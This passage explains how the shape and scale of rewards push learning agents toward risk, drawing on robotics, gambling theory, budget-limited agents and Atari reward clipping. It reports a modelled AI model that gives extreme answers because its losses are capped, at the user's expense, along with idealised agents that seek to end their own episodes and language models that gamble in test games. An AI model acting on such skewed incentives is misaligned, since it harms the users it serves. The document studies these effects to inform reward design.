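The slope of this expression with respect to s is (d² − s)/(2s²), which is positive as long as s is less than d². The robot therefore gains from more noise until w² + σ² equals d², and the best noise level is

σ² = d² − w².

If d is no greater than w, the slope is never positive and the best choice is no noise at all.

In the example, d is 1 and w is 0.5, so the best σ² is 0.75 and σ is about 0.87 metres. The expected reward rises from 0.135 to 0.303. About 24 per cent of parcels land within half a metre of the door, but 51 per cent land more than a metre away, which would never happen with a repeatable throw. The result worsens from −1 to −1.75 by the quadratic measure.

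The incentive to add noise grows with the average distance from the target. If the robot's throws fall three metres short on average, a repeatable throw earns about 0.000000015, while the best noise level, almost three metres, earns 0.10. In general, the reward at the best noise level is 0.607 × w/d, so it falls in inverse proportion to the distance d, while the reward for a repeatable throw falls much faster.

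All this assumes that the robot can't move its average closer to the door. A robot that can aim at the door has a d of 0, and noise only lowers its expected reward. So a saturating reward mainly produces gambling when the robot can't reliably reach the target.

### Choosing the width

The last column of the table uses a wider reward, with w = 2. One metre from the door is now inside the concave part of the curve, and every level of noise lowers the expected reward. But noise could raise the expected reward again if the robot's throws fell three metres short on average. To prevent this, the width has to be at least as large as the largest average miss among the options the robot will face.

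A wide reward, however, hardly distinguishes a good throw from a perfect one. Moving the parcel from half a metre away to the doorstep raises the narrow reward by 0.39 and the wide one by only 0.03. A designer who wants precision without encouraging the agent to seek noise can keep the narrow reward and subtract a quadratic penalty. With w = 0.5, subtracting 0.9x² is enough to make the combined curve concave everywhere.

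The width also sets the break-even probability from the previous section. Suppose a gamble puts the parcel either on the doorstep or so far away that its reward is almost 0. Success is then worth 1 and failure 0, so the break-even probability equals the reward of the safe option. With w = 0.5, a robot that can safely land the parcel one metre away will gamble at any chance of success above 13.5 per cent. If the safe option is two metres away, a chance of one in 2,900 is enough. With w = 2, the break-even probabilities for these distances are 88 and 61 per cent. Under the quadratic reward, a robot with a safe option one metre away will risk a ten-metre miss only if its chance of success is above 99 per cent.

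In a garden the parcel can also land to the left or right, and sideways noise never brings it closer on average. If the noise is equally large in n directions, the best noise level σ satisfies w² + σ² = d²/n, so noise raises the expected reward only when d is greater than w√n. For n = 2 and a width of 0.5 metres, this threshold is about 0.71 metres. A robot that can direct its noise along the line to the door still follows the original rule.

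### A robot that explores by gambling

While a robot is still learning, an appetite for unpredictable results can be useful. Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen (2015), in *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control*, describe a method called PILCO that relies on it deliberately. PILCO minimises a cost, which is 1 minus the saturating reward:

cost = 1 − exp(−d²/(2σ_c²)),

where d is the distance to the target and σ_c is the reward width.

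PILCO begins with random movements and records what happens. It fits the data with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the next position and how uncertain that prediction is. It then uses the model to predict how a trial would go under a candidate policy, representing the position at each step as a normal distribution. It calculates the expected cost from these distributions, using a multidimensional version of the formula above, and adjusts the policy to lower that cost. The robot tries the improved policy, which supplies more data, and the cycle repeats.

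Control engineers usually choose a quadratic cost. Deisenroth and colleagues avoided it as the default because it concentrates on the worst deviation along a predicted path, which gives little useful guidance while early predictions are very uncertain. With the saturating cost, a policy with unpredictable results scores better than one that is certain to end far from the target, so the robot tries unfamiliar movements at first. Once its predictions are close to the target, the same cost makes it prefer movements with predictable results.

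One test task was a simulated cart on a track with a half-metre pendulum hanging from it. The controller had to push the cart left and right to swing the pendulum up and balance it above the middle of the track. The reward width was 0.25 metres, so the tip of the pendulum had to rise above horizontal before the reward rose noticeably. At the start, the tip hangs one metre below its target, which is four widths away. A policy that is certain to leave it there earns a reward of 0.0003 per step. If the tip's position varied only along a straight line, the best noise level at that distance would raise the expected reward to 0.15.

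Deisenroth and colleagues trained PILCO on the task from eight random starts and tested each controller 20 times after every round of learning. After 15 to 20 seconds of recorded movement, about 95 per cent of the test runs succeeded. Other methods that learned the task from scratch had needed at least ten times as much data. On a real cart and pendulum, PILCO needed 17.5 seconds of data.

The team also ran the simulation with a model that kept its best predictions but discarded its uncertainty about them. Success fell from 94.52 per cent to zero. Without the uncertainty, early predictions far from the recorded data were essentially arbitrary, so the learning method had no direction in which to improve. The result shows that the method needs the uncertainty, but it doesn't show how much of the method's success comes from the shape of the cost function.

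An extension of PILCO adds a penalty for hitting obstacles. While the model's predictions were still uncertain, the robot kept well away from obstacles, and it never hit one, even during training. A robot can thus favor uncertainty in one place and avoid it in another, depending on how the cost function curves there.

### Noise that practice does not remove

The σ² in the formula combines two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data and shrinks as the robot learns, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the environment and remains however much the robot practises. PILCO treats its uncertainty about the model as if it were noise, as its developers acknowledge, so it favours both kinds equally.

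A reward shape that produces useful exploration in a predictable environment can produce permanent gambling in a stochastic one. Suppose the delivery robot tries a new way of throwing because it can't predict where the parcel will land. After 20 throws it knows, and it will keep the new technique only if the results are good. Now suppose it throws into a gusty wind because the gusts sometimes carry the parcel to the door. Another 20 throws will give it a better estimate of how widely the landing points spread, but they won't narrow the spread, so the robot will keep throwing into the wind.

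The shape also doesn't reliably produce exploration. Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause (2020), in *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning*, tested methods that, like PILCO, average over both kinds of uncertainty. The task was to swing up a pendulum, with rewards only near the top. All the methods solved it when movement carried no penalty, but the averaging methods left the pendulum hanging when each movement was penalized.

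The robot stays still for the same reason that the car never moves. An untrained model assigns the swing too low a chance of success to justify the effort, so the robot never collects the data that would correct the model.

Curi and colleagues proposed a planner that is optimistic about what it has not yet learned. At each step of an imagined trial, it can choose the most favourable result still plausible under the model, but it averages over ordinary noise as before. With this planner, the pendulum swung up reliably despite the penalties.

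*Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions* (2023) reports a milder result on a similar pendulum task with penalties for movement. A popular method that explores by adding randomness to its actions soon settled on applying no force, but every method that learned a model avoided this, including one without optimism. So averaging over uncertainty does not always leave a robot stuck. The paper also notes that noise in the environment can help a robot find rare rewards by chance, although a method designed to seek out the unknown has to filter out that noise.

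More recently, Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *SOMBRL*, simplified the optimistic approach by adding a bonus to the reward:

reward + λ × (uncertainty that more data would reduce),

where λ sets the strength of the bonus. They tested it on a fast radio-controlled car that had to learn a drifting parking manoeuvre. In simulation, methods with and without the bonus did about equally well when the reward gave guidance throughout the manoeuvre, but the method without it fell behind as rewards became sparser. On the real car with a sparse reward, that method succeeded in one of five attempts and otherwise stayed at the starting position. With the bonus, the car learned the manoeuvre in 20 trials.

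A bonus of this kind encourages the robot to try what it does not understand, and it shrinks as the robot learns. Because the bonus handles exploration, the designer can choose the shape of the main reward according to how much a wide miss matters. PILCO's cost combines these two decisions. With a quadratic reward and an exploration bonus, the delivery robot would investigate the new throw without developing a lasting preference for gusty conditions.

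### A gambler with a goal

So far the robot has made one throw at a time. When an agent makes several risky choices in a row, a reward based only on the target can make it repeatedly accept bets that lose money on average.

A gambler has $2 and wants at least $6. She can make up to four bets, each a whole number of dollars up to the amount she has. She has a 40 per cent chance of winning an amount equal to her stake and otherwise loses the stake, so she loses an average of 20 cents per dollar staked. Her reward is 1 if she finishes with $6 or more and 0 otherwise, so her expected return equals her chance of reaching the goal.

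Backward induction finds the best strategy by starting from the last bet. With one bet left, she needs at least $3 to have any chance, because a bet can at most double her money. With $3, $4 or $5, her chance is 40 per cent. She can use these values to work out the best choice with two bets left, then with three, and so on.

| Bets left | $1 | $2 | $3 | $4 | $5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
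| 2 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.064 | 0.16 | 0.4 | 0.496 | 0.64 |

For example, the entry for $5 with two bets left comes from staking $1. She has a 0.4 chance of winning and reaching $6. If she loses, she has $4 and one more bet, which adds 0.6 × 0.4 to her chance of reaching $6.

At the start she has $2 and four bets, and three options:

- Stake nothing, which leaves her with $2 and three bets: 0.16.
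- Stake $1: 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.064 = 0.1984.
- Stake $2: 0.4 × 0.496 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.1984.

Her best chance is therefore just under 20 per cent, and she can get it with either stake. If she starts with $2 and always stakes as much as she can use, she finishes with nothing 74 per cent of the time and with $2 about 6 per cent of the time. On average she ends up with $1.31.

The gambler bets because her reward for keeping the $2 is 0, the same as for losing it, which makes her break-even probability 0. She would keep the $2 if her reward were her final number of dollars. She would also leave without betting if the designer gave her a reward of more than 0.1984 for doing so.

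### Bold play

The mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage proved in the 1960s that when a gambler in a losing game can place any number of bets, her best strategy is to stake everything she has each time, or just enough to reach the goal if that is less. They called this bold play. In *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted*, Schweinsberg (2004) states the rule for a goal of 1 and a current fortune of f as always betting the smaller of f and 1 − f.

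Wang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *The Gambler's Problem and Beyond*, give the intuition. A gambler who plays until she either reaches the goal or goes broke finishes with 1 or 0, so her chance of success equals her average final fortune. Each bet lowers that average by a fixed share of the stake. With a 40 per cent chance of winning, this gives

chance of success = f − 0.2 × (average total amount staked).

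To improve her chance of reaching the goal, she should stake as little as possible in total, and a few large bets usually add up to less than many small ones. With $2, a goal of $6 and unlimited time, bold play succeeds 21 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for betting $1 at a time. If she bets one cent at a time, her chance is less than one in 10⁷⁰, because she would have to stake her money over and over at losing odds to reach $6.

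Other strategies sometimes do as well as bold play, as the tie between staking $1 and $2 showed. The value of each additional dollar also rises and falls. With unlimited bets, the gambler's first five dollars add 0.08, 0.13, 0.19, 0.13 and 0.19 to her chance of success, and the sixth adds 0.28. The same unevenness repeats on a finer scale within each step, and Wang and colleagues prove that the curve of her chances is a fractal. The curve lies below the straight line from 0 to the goal, as a convex curve would, but its unevenness makes Jensen's inequality a less direct guide here than it was for a single throw.

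The theorem depends on several conditions:

- The game has to be unfavourable. If each bet wins more than half the time and bets are in whole dollars, the gambler should stake $1 at a time.
- The chance of winning has to stay the same. If it varies with how much money she has, bold play may not be optimal.
- A cap on the size of a bet can matter. Bold play up to the cap remains optimal if the cap is exactly a third, a quarter or another such whole-number fraction of the goal. Heath, Pruitt and Sudderth (1972), in *Subfair red-and-black with a limit*, showed that it can fail for caps between these fractions. Schweinsberg proved that when the cap is an irrational fraction of the goal, a slightly smaller bet is better at some point in every losing game.
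- A limit on the number of bets does no harm in the example. Yao (2007), in *On Optimality of Bold Play for Discounted Dubins-Savage Gambling Problems*, proved that bold play remains optimal if each bet has at most an even chance of winning and pays no more than its stake.

These exceptions change how much the gambler should bet, but they give her no reason to keep her money, because any amount short of the goal still earns no reward.

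### Planning to beat a threshold

The same pattern appears in competitions, where an agent has to beat an opponent's score or a time limit. McMillen and Veloso (2007) studied it in *Thresholded Rewards*, using a simplified model of robot soccer in which a team chooses one of three styles of play at each of 120 time steps.

| Style | Chance of scoring | Chance of conceding | Average change in goal difference |
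|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| Offensive | 25% | 50% | −0.25 |
| Defensive | 1% | 2% | −0.01 |

A team that maximises its expected goal difference always plays the balanced style. It wins 44.2 per cent of its games, loses 44.2 per cent and ties the rest. McMillen and Veloso instead gave the team 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss, and solved the game by backward induction over the score and the time remaining. Under the resulting policy, the team attacks when it is behind near the end and defends when it is ahead. It wins about 50 per cent of games and loses 35 per cent.

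For instance, when the agent is one goal down with one step left, the balanced style gives it a 5 per cent chance of tying and the offensive style gives it a 25 per cent chance. The offensive style will more often concede a second goal, but losing by two counts the same as losing by one.

McMillen and Veloso then generated 5,000 random variants of the game in which the opponent was more likely to score whatever the team did. Maximising goal difference gave an average result of −0.07 on the scale from −1 to 1, while playing for the win gave 0.20. A weaker team can therefore win more often than it loses by choosing when to take risks.

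The extra risk helps achieve the real goal in soccer because the threshold is part of the rules, but it would not for a delivery robot with an all-or-nothing reward.

Solving for the score and the time together becomes slow in large problems. In *Risk-Variant Policy Switching to Exceed Reward Thresholds*, Kane and Simmons (2012) instead prepare a risk-neutral policy and a risk-seeking policy in advance and record the range of returns each produces from every state. At each step, their planner follows whichever policy is more likely to lift the total above the threshold.

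In one test, a driver had to deliver a pizza across a grid without exceeding a points limit. A careful move used 6 points and advanced one square 80 per cent of the time. A risky move used 2 points, usually went nowhere, and occasionally advanced one or two squares. The careful move used an average of 7.5 points per square gained and the risky one 8.7, so the risk-neutral policy used only careful moves. But a driver who could no longer meet the limit with careful moves might still meet it by getting lucky with a risky one. Over 10,000 runs, switching to risky moves in that situation reduced failures from 3,120 to 2,166 with a lenient limit, and from 6,285 to 3,844 with a strict one.

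An exact solution did about as well, but it had to include the running total in the state, which increased the number of states from 200 to 30,000 and the planning time from minutes to about 18 hours.

The planner also played a version of the video game Super Mario. In a simplified statistical model of the game, switching reduced failures by 18 to 20 per cent. In the game itself, it reduced them by only 2 per cent, from 838 to 821 in 1,000 runs, a difference that could be due to chance. Kane and Simmons had built the model from average rewards, and it somewhat overestimated the game's returns.

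## Failures whose cost is cut off

The designer chooses to make a saturating reward level off, but an agent's losses from failure can level off even when the designer has specified a large penalty. The episode may end before the harm appears, the agent may have only a small budget to lose, or the learning software may limit the size of rewards before the agent receives them. The agent then loses no more from an extreme failure than from a mild one, so it accepts worse odds.

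### Episodes that end at the failure

Suppose the delivery robot slips on the icy path and breaks a gas pipe, leaving the house without heating for a week. The episode ended at the slip, so the robot's return is still −10, and it will still take the path at any chance of success above 18 per cent. If the designer subtracted another 500 points for the week without heating, the robot would take the path only if its chance of success were above 85 per cent.

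In reinforcement learning, an agent normally receives no further rewards or penalties after an episode ends. In the model of *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (2022), an outside party such as a human supervisor can stop the agent, which then stays in a state where every reward is 0. The agent loses only the rewards it would have earned by carrying on. If it expected 3 more points when an accident ended the episode, it loses 3 points, however much the accident harms anyone else.

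An agent that expects to lose points by continuing has a reason to end the episode. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves this for an idealised agent that knows how its environment works. When all rewards are negative, the agent seeks out actions that are certain to end its existence, because the reward of 0 that follows is better than any future in which it continues. It avoids those actions when rewards are never negative.

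Many Atari video games, long a standard test for learning agents, also give no direct penalty for dying. *Self Punishment and Reward Backfill for Deep Q-Learning* (2020) points out that a fatal move usually earns 0, the same as a harmless one. The agent can tell the two apart only by estimating the rewards it will miss, and those estimates are poor early in training. The paper proposes subtracting a penalty whenever a move is fatal. The robot's designer could do the same for the broken pipe at the moment of the slip, as long as someone has worked out what the damage costs.

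### A budget that cannot go below zero

Under limited liability, shareholders of a bankrupt company lose what they invested but don't have to pay the company's remaining debts. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) shows how the same protection arises for an agent that has to stop when its resources run out. Its model generalises the one in *The Survival Bandit Problem* (Riou, Honda and Sugiyama, 2022), in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with uncertain payoffs and has to stop once its budget reaches zero.

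The agent begins with a budget b and has a fixed number of rounds to play. In each round it chooses an action, chance determines the outcome, and the outcome's reward R changes the budget:

new budget = b + max(−b, R).

If R is −100 and the budget is 10, the agent loses 10 and the game ends. The term max(−b, R) is the clipped reward, and the agent maximises the expected sum of clipped rewards. Its value at budget b, meaning the expected return from that point on, has two parts:

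v(b) = E[max(−b, R)] + Σ P(b′) v′(b′),

where E stands for the average, b′ is the next budget, v′ is the value with one round fewer to play, and the sum covers only budgets above zero. The first part contains the limited liability. It invites risk, because it ignores any loss beyond the budget. The second part is the value of survival, and it invites caution, because an agent that runs out of budget earns nothing in later rounds.

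Jarne Ornia and colleagues illustrate the model with an AI assistant whose budget is the user's accumulated satisfaction. If it reaches zero, the user ends the conversation. An answer can leave the user very dissatisfied (−100), dissatisfied (−20), neutral (1) or satisfied (10), and the assistant has three options:

| Action | Possible outcomes | True expected reward | Clipped expected reward at budget 10 |
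|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | neutral for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 90% satisfied, 10% dissatisfied | 7 | 8 |
| Extreme, very detailed answer | 95% satisfied, 5% very dissatisfied | 4.5 | 9 |

At a budget of 10, the assistant loses 10 points from either bad outcome. The moderate answer is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 to the assistant, and the extreme answer is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9. With one round left, the assistant picks the extreme answer. The user still takes the full loss from a very bad answer, so the extreme answer is worth 4.5 to the user on average, compared with 7 for the moderate answer.

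With one round left, the assistant keeps choosing the extreme answer until its budget reaches 50. At that point it loses 50 points if the user is very dissatisfied, and the extreme and moderate answers both have an expected reward of 7. Above 50, the moderate answer is better. Raising the budget from 10 to 50 therefore lowers the assistant's expected reward in the last round from 9 to 7, because it has more to lose. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that in the last round of any such game, a larger budget never raises the expected clipped reward.

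### When the agent is bold, cautious or neutral

Survival becomes more valuable when there are more rounds to play. At a budget of 10, the extreme answer earns 8 more points in the current round than a request for detail, but it has a 5 per cent chance of ending the conversation. If the remaining rounds were worth the same whatever the budget, asking would be better once they were worth more than 160 points, or about 23 rounds at 7 points each. But a successful extreme answer also leaves the assistant with a larger budget, so in the policies that Jarne Ornia and colleagues calculated, the assistant doesn't give up the extreme answer until somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds.

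At a budget of 20 or less, the assistant prolongs the conversation by asking for more detail, gaining one point of satisfaction per round, rather than switching to the moderate answer. Either bad outcome ends the conversation at these budgets, and the moderate answer is twice as likely to produce one. It is worse than the extreme answer in both parts of the formula, however many rounds remain. Above 20, a single dissatisfied reaction no longer ends the conversation, and with enough rounds to play, the assistant eventually chooses the moderate answer.

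The theorems give general conditions for each kind of behaviour:

- Near the end, an agent with a small enough budget chooses the action with the best upside, meaning its expected reward when every bad outcome counts as 0. For the assistant's three options, the upsides are 1, 9 and 9.5. The advantage in upside has to exceed the budget plus an allowance for future rounds, which is zero in the last round.
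- Over a long horizon, an agent with a small budget chooses the action most likely to keep it in the game. The theorem applies if that action's advantage in survival outweighs both the immediate reward it gives up and the differences in future value between one budget and another. As the horizon grows, the future is worth more and a smaller advantage in survival is enough.
- With a large budget, the agent chooses the action with the highest true expected reward. A budget equal to the largest possible gain or loss multiplied by the number of rounds left is always sufficient, so the agent needs less as the end approaches.

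Each condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the assistant's last round, the theorem on upside guarantees the extreme answer only up to a budget of 0.5, but the assistant chooses it up to 50. The theorem on large budgets guarantees the moderate answer for budgets of 100 or more. The theorems establish that the three kinds of behaviour exist, but a designer who wants to know the budgets at which the behaviour changes has to solve the particular problem.

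Jarne Ornia and colleagues call the first behaviour risk-seeking. It isn't risk-seeking in the usual sense, because the assistant chooses the extreme answer for its higher average after clipping.

*Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (2026) found a similar mixture of caution and desperation in a model with two actions and known odds, where reaching a boundary ends the process for good. Rewards are linear, so the reward curve itself neither encourages nor discourages variance in outcomes. The paper shows that the boundary is enough to produce patterns like those psychologists have documented in people, such as loss aversion, but leaves open whether it explains them in people.

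Economists have long worried about the same incentive in companies. In DeMarzo, Livdan and Tchistyi's *Risking Other People's Money*, investors have to cut a manager's rewards after poor results to prevent shirking. The manager then has less to lose and will expose the firm to a small chance of disaster for short-term profit. But Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz (2019) found in *Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?* that troubled American banks in 1985–1994 and 2005–2014 reduced their risk by slowing their lending, issuing equity and cutting dividends. Limited liability is one incentive among several. A bank that hopes to survive and is watched by regulators may behave more like the assistant with hundreds of rounds left than the assistant with one.

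### Simulations and language models

To measure the effect of the budget, Jarne Ornia and colleagues compared the best policy with a benchmark that gets the highest true expected reward in every round and never runs out of budget. For the assistant, that benchmark is 7 points per round. At low budgets and short horizons, the best policy beats the benchmark because losses beyond the budget don't count. Over longer horizons, it does worse than the benchmark because the assistant has to use some rounds for safe, low-reward actions. This shortfall is greatest at low budgets. As the budget grows, the difference between the policy and the benchmark shrinks towards zero. A randomly generated problem with ten actions and rewards from −20 to 20 showed the same pattern.

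In a third problem, only clipping gives the player a reason to gamble. A silver coin always pays $1, while a gold coin wins or loses $10 with equal probability and so pays nothing on average before clipping. In the last round, a player with b dollars, where b is at most 10, expects to gain 5 − b/2 dollars from the gold coin after clipping. Gold is therefore better for a player with less than $8. With $1 and three rounds left, starting with gold gives an expected final wealth of about $6.88, against $6.50 for starting with silver. With ten rounds left, the player should start with silver.

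In the paper's appendix, the researchers tested five language models on this game. Three were reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash answered directly. In the prompt, the researchers gave the model $1 and told it to maximise expected returns.

| Version of the game | Reasoning models | Other models |
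|---|---|---|
| Ten rounds | silver | silver |
| Three rounds, as much thinking as needed | gold | silver |
| Three rounds, answer without thinking | silver | not reported |

The reasoning models' choices match the theory, and Jarne Ornia and colleagues suggest that more capable reasoning brings out the gambling. They present the test as an illustration, not as statistical evidence, and the models date from 2024 and 2025. The prompt also leaves unclear whether a player with $1 who loses $10 still owes the other $9 after the money runs out and play stops. If the debt counts, silver is the right choice in every version, and GPT-4o's printed answer treats the loss as a full $10.

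The reasoning models didn't apply limited liability consistently either. Gemini 2.5 Pro capped the loss in its three-round calculation, but in the ten-round game it counted the full $10 loss in the last round and reached the right answer through faulty arithmetic.

Language models also go bankrupt when no loss is cut off. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025), models could bet from a bankroll on a game that they won 30 per cent of the time and that paid three times the stake, for an average loss of 10 cents per dollar bet. In one arm of the experiment, the bankruptcy rate across four models rose from 11.5 per cent with the barest prompt to 59 per cent with all five optional pieces of text, two of which stated the payout and the odds. The extra text in general seems to have driven the increase. Among prompts with the same number of optional pieces, those that stated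 both the payout and the odds led to fewer bankruptcies. A player can't lose more than the stake, so limited liability gives no reason to bet in this game, and a model that maximised its expected money would keep its bankroll. Bankruptcy alone is therefore poor evidence that a model is exploiting a cap on its losses.

### Why a larger penalty does nothing

A designer who notices the assistant's extreme answers might raise the penalty for a very dissatisfied user from 100 to a million. The true expected reward of the extreme answer would fall to about −50,000. But at a budget of 10, max(−10, −1,000,000) is still −10, so the assistant would still value the answer at 9.

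The budget replaces the penalty in the break-even formula. Suppose that in the last round a safe action earns 1, while a gamble earns 10 if it succeeds and loses 1,000 if it fails. For a budget b of up to 1,000, the gamble breaks even when its probability of success is (1 + b) / (10 + b).

| Budget | Cost of failure to the agent | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 18% |
| 10 | 10 | 55% |
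| 100 | 100 | 92% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 99% |

Raising the penalty to a million changes none of these figures. A larger penalty helps only while it is smaller than the agent's budget.

Raising the reward for the safe outcome can work, because the budget doesn't limit gains. If the designer makes a neutral reaction worth more than 9 points, the assistant with a budget of 10 asks for more detail in its last round. But a permanent bonus of that size would also make it ask when it has plenty of budget and a moderate answer would serve the user better. The designer therefore has to give the bonus only when the budget is low, which the model allows.

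This works because asking for detail and giving an extreme answer have no outcome in common. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that whenever two actions share no outcomes, a large enough bonus for the outcomes of one will keep the agent away from the other. The designer in their model can reward outcomes but not actions directly, so if the assistant couldn't ask for detail, a bonus for satisfied users would reward both the moderate and the extreme answer, and the extreme one slightly more often. The researchers conclude that a designer with a low budget could then no longer rule out a very dissatisfied user.

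With the assistant's numbers, the designer could get it to choose the moderate answer when it has a budget of 10 and one round left. Only that answer can leave a user merely dissatisfied, so any reward above 0 for that reaction would be enough. But this would reward the assistant for disappointing people. If every available answer carried some chance of a very dissatisfied user, no set of bonuses could remove the risk.

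The designer can also have the agent plan over more rounds, which makes survival more valuable. Jarne Ornia and colleagues estimate that the number of extra rounds needed is roughly proportional to the agent's current value divided by the safe action's advantage in survival probability. If that advantage is small, the agent has to plan over many more rounds.

These results depend on the budget rule. In many simulated tasks, the designer can apply the full penalty on the last step even if the agent has nothing left, which removes the cap. The delivery robot has no budget, so a wreck with a reward of −1,000 takes the full 1,000 points from its total. The model also has a single resource, known probabilities, an agent that plans perfectly, and one number for both the reward and the resource. A robot that earns points for deliveries but stops when its battery is empty would need a budget separate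 from its reward. Its incentives could differ, because an accident could lose it many points without draining the battery.

### Reward clipping in Atari agents

For several years, researchers capped rewards in Atari games. In 2015, a program called DQN learned to play dozens of these games with one set of training settings. Point values vary widely between games. A point in Pong is worth 1, while eating a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can earn 1,600. To handle this, DQN's designers clipped every reward to the range from −1 to 1, so eating a ghost counted no more than eating a pellet.

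Clipping can make an agent too timid or too bold. Suppose a safe target earns 10 points and a gamble earns 1,000 or nothing. The gamble is worth taking if the chance of winning is above 1 per cent, but clipping reduces both the 10 and the 1,000 to 1, so the agent has no reason to gamble. Now suppose the safe option earns 0 and the gamble either wins 1 point or loses 100. The gamble is worth taking only if the chance of winning is above 99 per cent, but clipping lowers that threshold to 50 per cent.

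In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) wanted agents to avoid outcomes that a human overseer had declared catastrophic. In one comparison, they penalized the agent for each catastrophe but did not prevent it from causing one. For Pong and Road Runner, they set the penalty higher than the most the agent could earn in an episode, so no later reward could make up for a catastrophe. They couldn't do this in Space Invaders, where a catastrophe meant shooting one's own defensive barriers, because that agent used clipped rewards, which capped the penalty at the reward for a single hit. Even with the larger penalties, the agents in Pong and Road Runner kept causing catastrophes at a low rate.

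Simply turning clipping off caused another problem. A neural network learns by making small corrections whose size depends on the size of its errors. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, found that without clipping, the typical size of these corrections varied more than a millionfold across 57 Atari games, so no single learning rate could suit every game.

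Their solution, Pop-Art, keeps the original rewards and rescales the numbers that the network learns to predict. It tracks the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the target returns, and trains the network on

(target − μ) / σ.

Whenever μ and σ change, Pop-Art adjusts the network's last layer so that its predictions in real points stay the same. Suppose μ is 10, σ is 20 and the network outputs 0.5 for some position, which corresponds to 20 points. If a run of large rewards raises μ to 30 and σ to 200, Pop-Art changes the output to −0.05, which still corresponds to 20 points. This rescaling is a positive affine transformation, so unlike clipping, it doesn't change which gambles are worth taking.

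With Pop-Art in place of clipping, the Ms. Pac-Man agent learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher. The agent with Pop-Art did at least as well as the agent with clipping in 32 of the 57 games. The median score barely changed, but scores rose sharply in some games and fell sharply in others.

In Time Pilot, training on the true rewards led to a worse score than training on clipped ones. The Pop-Art agent learned to shoot a mothership quickly, which earned many points and took it to the next level. The clipped agent shot at anything that moved, and this safer strategy scored more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute this partly to the discount factor of 0.99, which gave little weight to rewards more than a dozen or so seconds away, a limitation that clipping happened to offset.

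Two years later, *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) used the method to train one agent on all 57 games at once. Its median score was 101 per cent of human performance with the original rewards and 110 per cent with clipped ones. Without Pop-Art, the same kind of agent barely reached 60 per cent with clipped rewards and scored close to zero with the original ones. Clipping remained common. As *Return-based Scaling* (2021) explains, an agent that collects as many rewards as possible, whatever their size, happens to do well in many Atari games. A designer can't count on this in a task where one failure matters more than a thousand small successes.

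Adaptive normalisation doesn't solve every problem of reward scale. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) tested a standard learning method with and without Pop-Art on Catch, a simple game in which the agent must catch a falling object. With all rewards multiplied by 1,000, the plain method scored about 0.002 and the Pop-Art version 0.996, close to a perfect 1. With all rewards divided by 1,000, both versions played at about chance level.

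## What changes when rewards are rescaled

Multiplying every reward in Catch by 1,000 ruined one program's training, although the best way to catch the object stayed the same. Other changes that look just as harmless alter the best behaviour. "Rescaling" can mean several operations, and a choice between two routes illustrates the effect of each.

Suppose an agent can take a sure route to its goal in 10 steps or a short one in 2. The sure route always ends with a reward of 1. In 80 per cent of cases the short route also ends with a reward of 1, but in the rest it ends with −1, so its final reward averages 0.6. Each step gives a reward of −0.04. The expected return is 1 − 10 × 0.04 = 0.60 for the sure route and 0.6 − 2 × 0.04 = 0.52 for the short one.

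| Change | Sure route | Short route | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.52 | sure |
| Multiply every reward by 10 | 6.0 | 5.2 | sure |
| Subtract 0.02 from the reward at every step | 0.40 | 0.48 | short |
| Raise the reward for failure from −1 to −0.5 | 0.60 | 0.62 | short |
| Cube the return | 0.22 | 0.37 | short |

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number k turns the return into

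kR₁ + γkR₂ + γ²kR₃ + … = kG,

which is a positive affine transformation, so the best policy stays the best. Stanford's *CS234 ProblemSession2 Solutions* use this to squeeze returns into a convenient range. If rewards lie between 0 and 100 and γ is 0.99, no return can exceed 100/(1 − 0.99) = 10,000. Dividing every reward by 10,000 puts all returns between 0 and 1 without changing the best policy.

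Raising the reward for failure relative to the other rewards lowers the break-even probability. With step costs included, the short route originally returns 0.92 if it succeeds and −1.08 if it fails, so the agent needs a success rate of 84 per cent to prefer it. The higher failure reward reduces this to 79 per cent, and because the route succeeds 80 per cent of the time, the agent now prefers it.

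Cubing the return changes the agent's attitude to risk, as it did for the delivery robot. It reduces the guaranteed return of 0.60 to 0.22, but the lucky return of 0.92 only to 0.78. Other functions, such as an exponential, can make the agent more or less willing to take risks.

### Adding a constant at every step

Adding a constant c to every reward adds c × T to the undiscounted return of an episode with T steps. If all episodes last equally long, every option's return changes by the same amount and the agent's choice stays the same. But the agent's actions often determine how long an episode lasts. In the table, subtracting 0.02 per step lowers the return of the sure route by 0.2 and that of the short route by 0.04, which reverses their order.

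A constant bonus has the opposite effect. If each step added 0.04 to the total reward instead of subtracting it, an agent able to walk in circles would earn more by doing so forever than by finishing. A designer who wants to shift the rewards by a constant, perhaps to remove negative numbers, can avoid this by running every episode for the same number of steps and adding the constant at each one, even after the agent reaches the goal.

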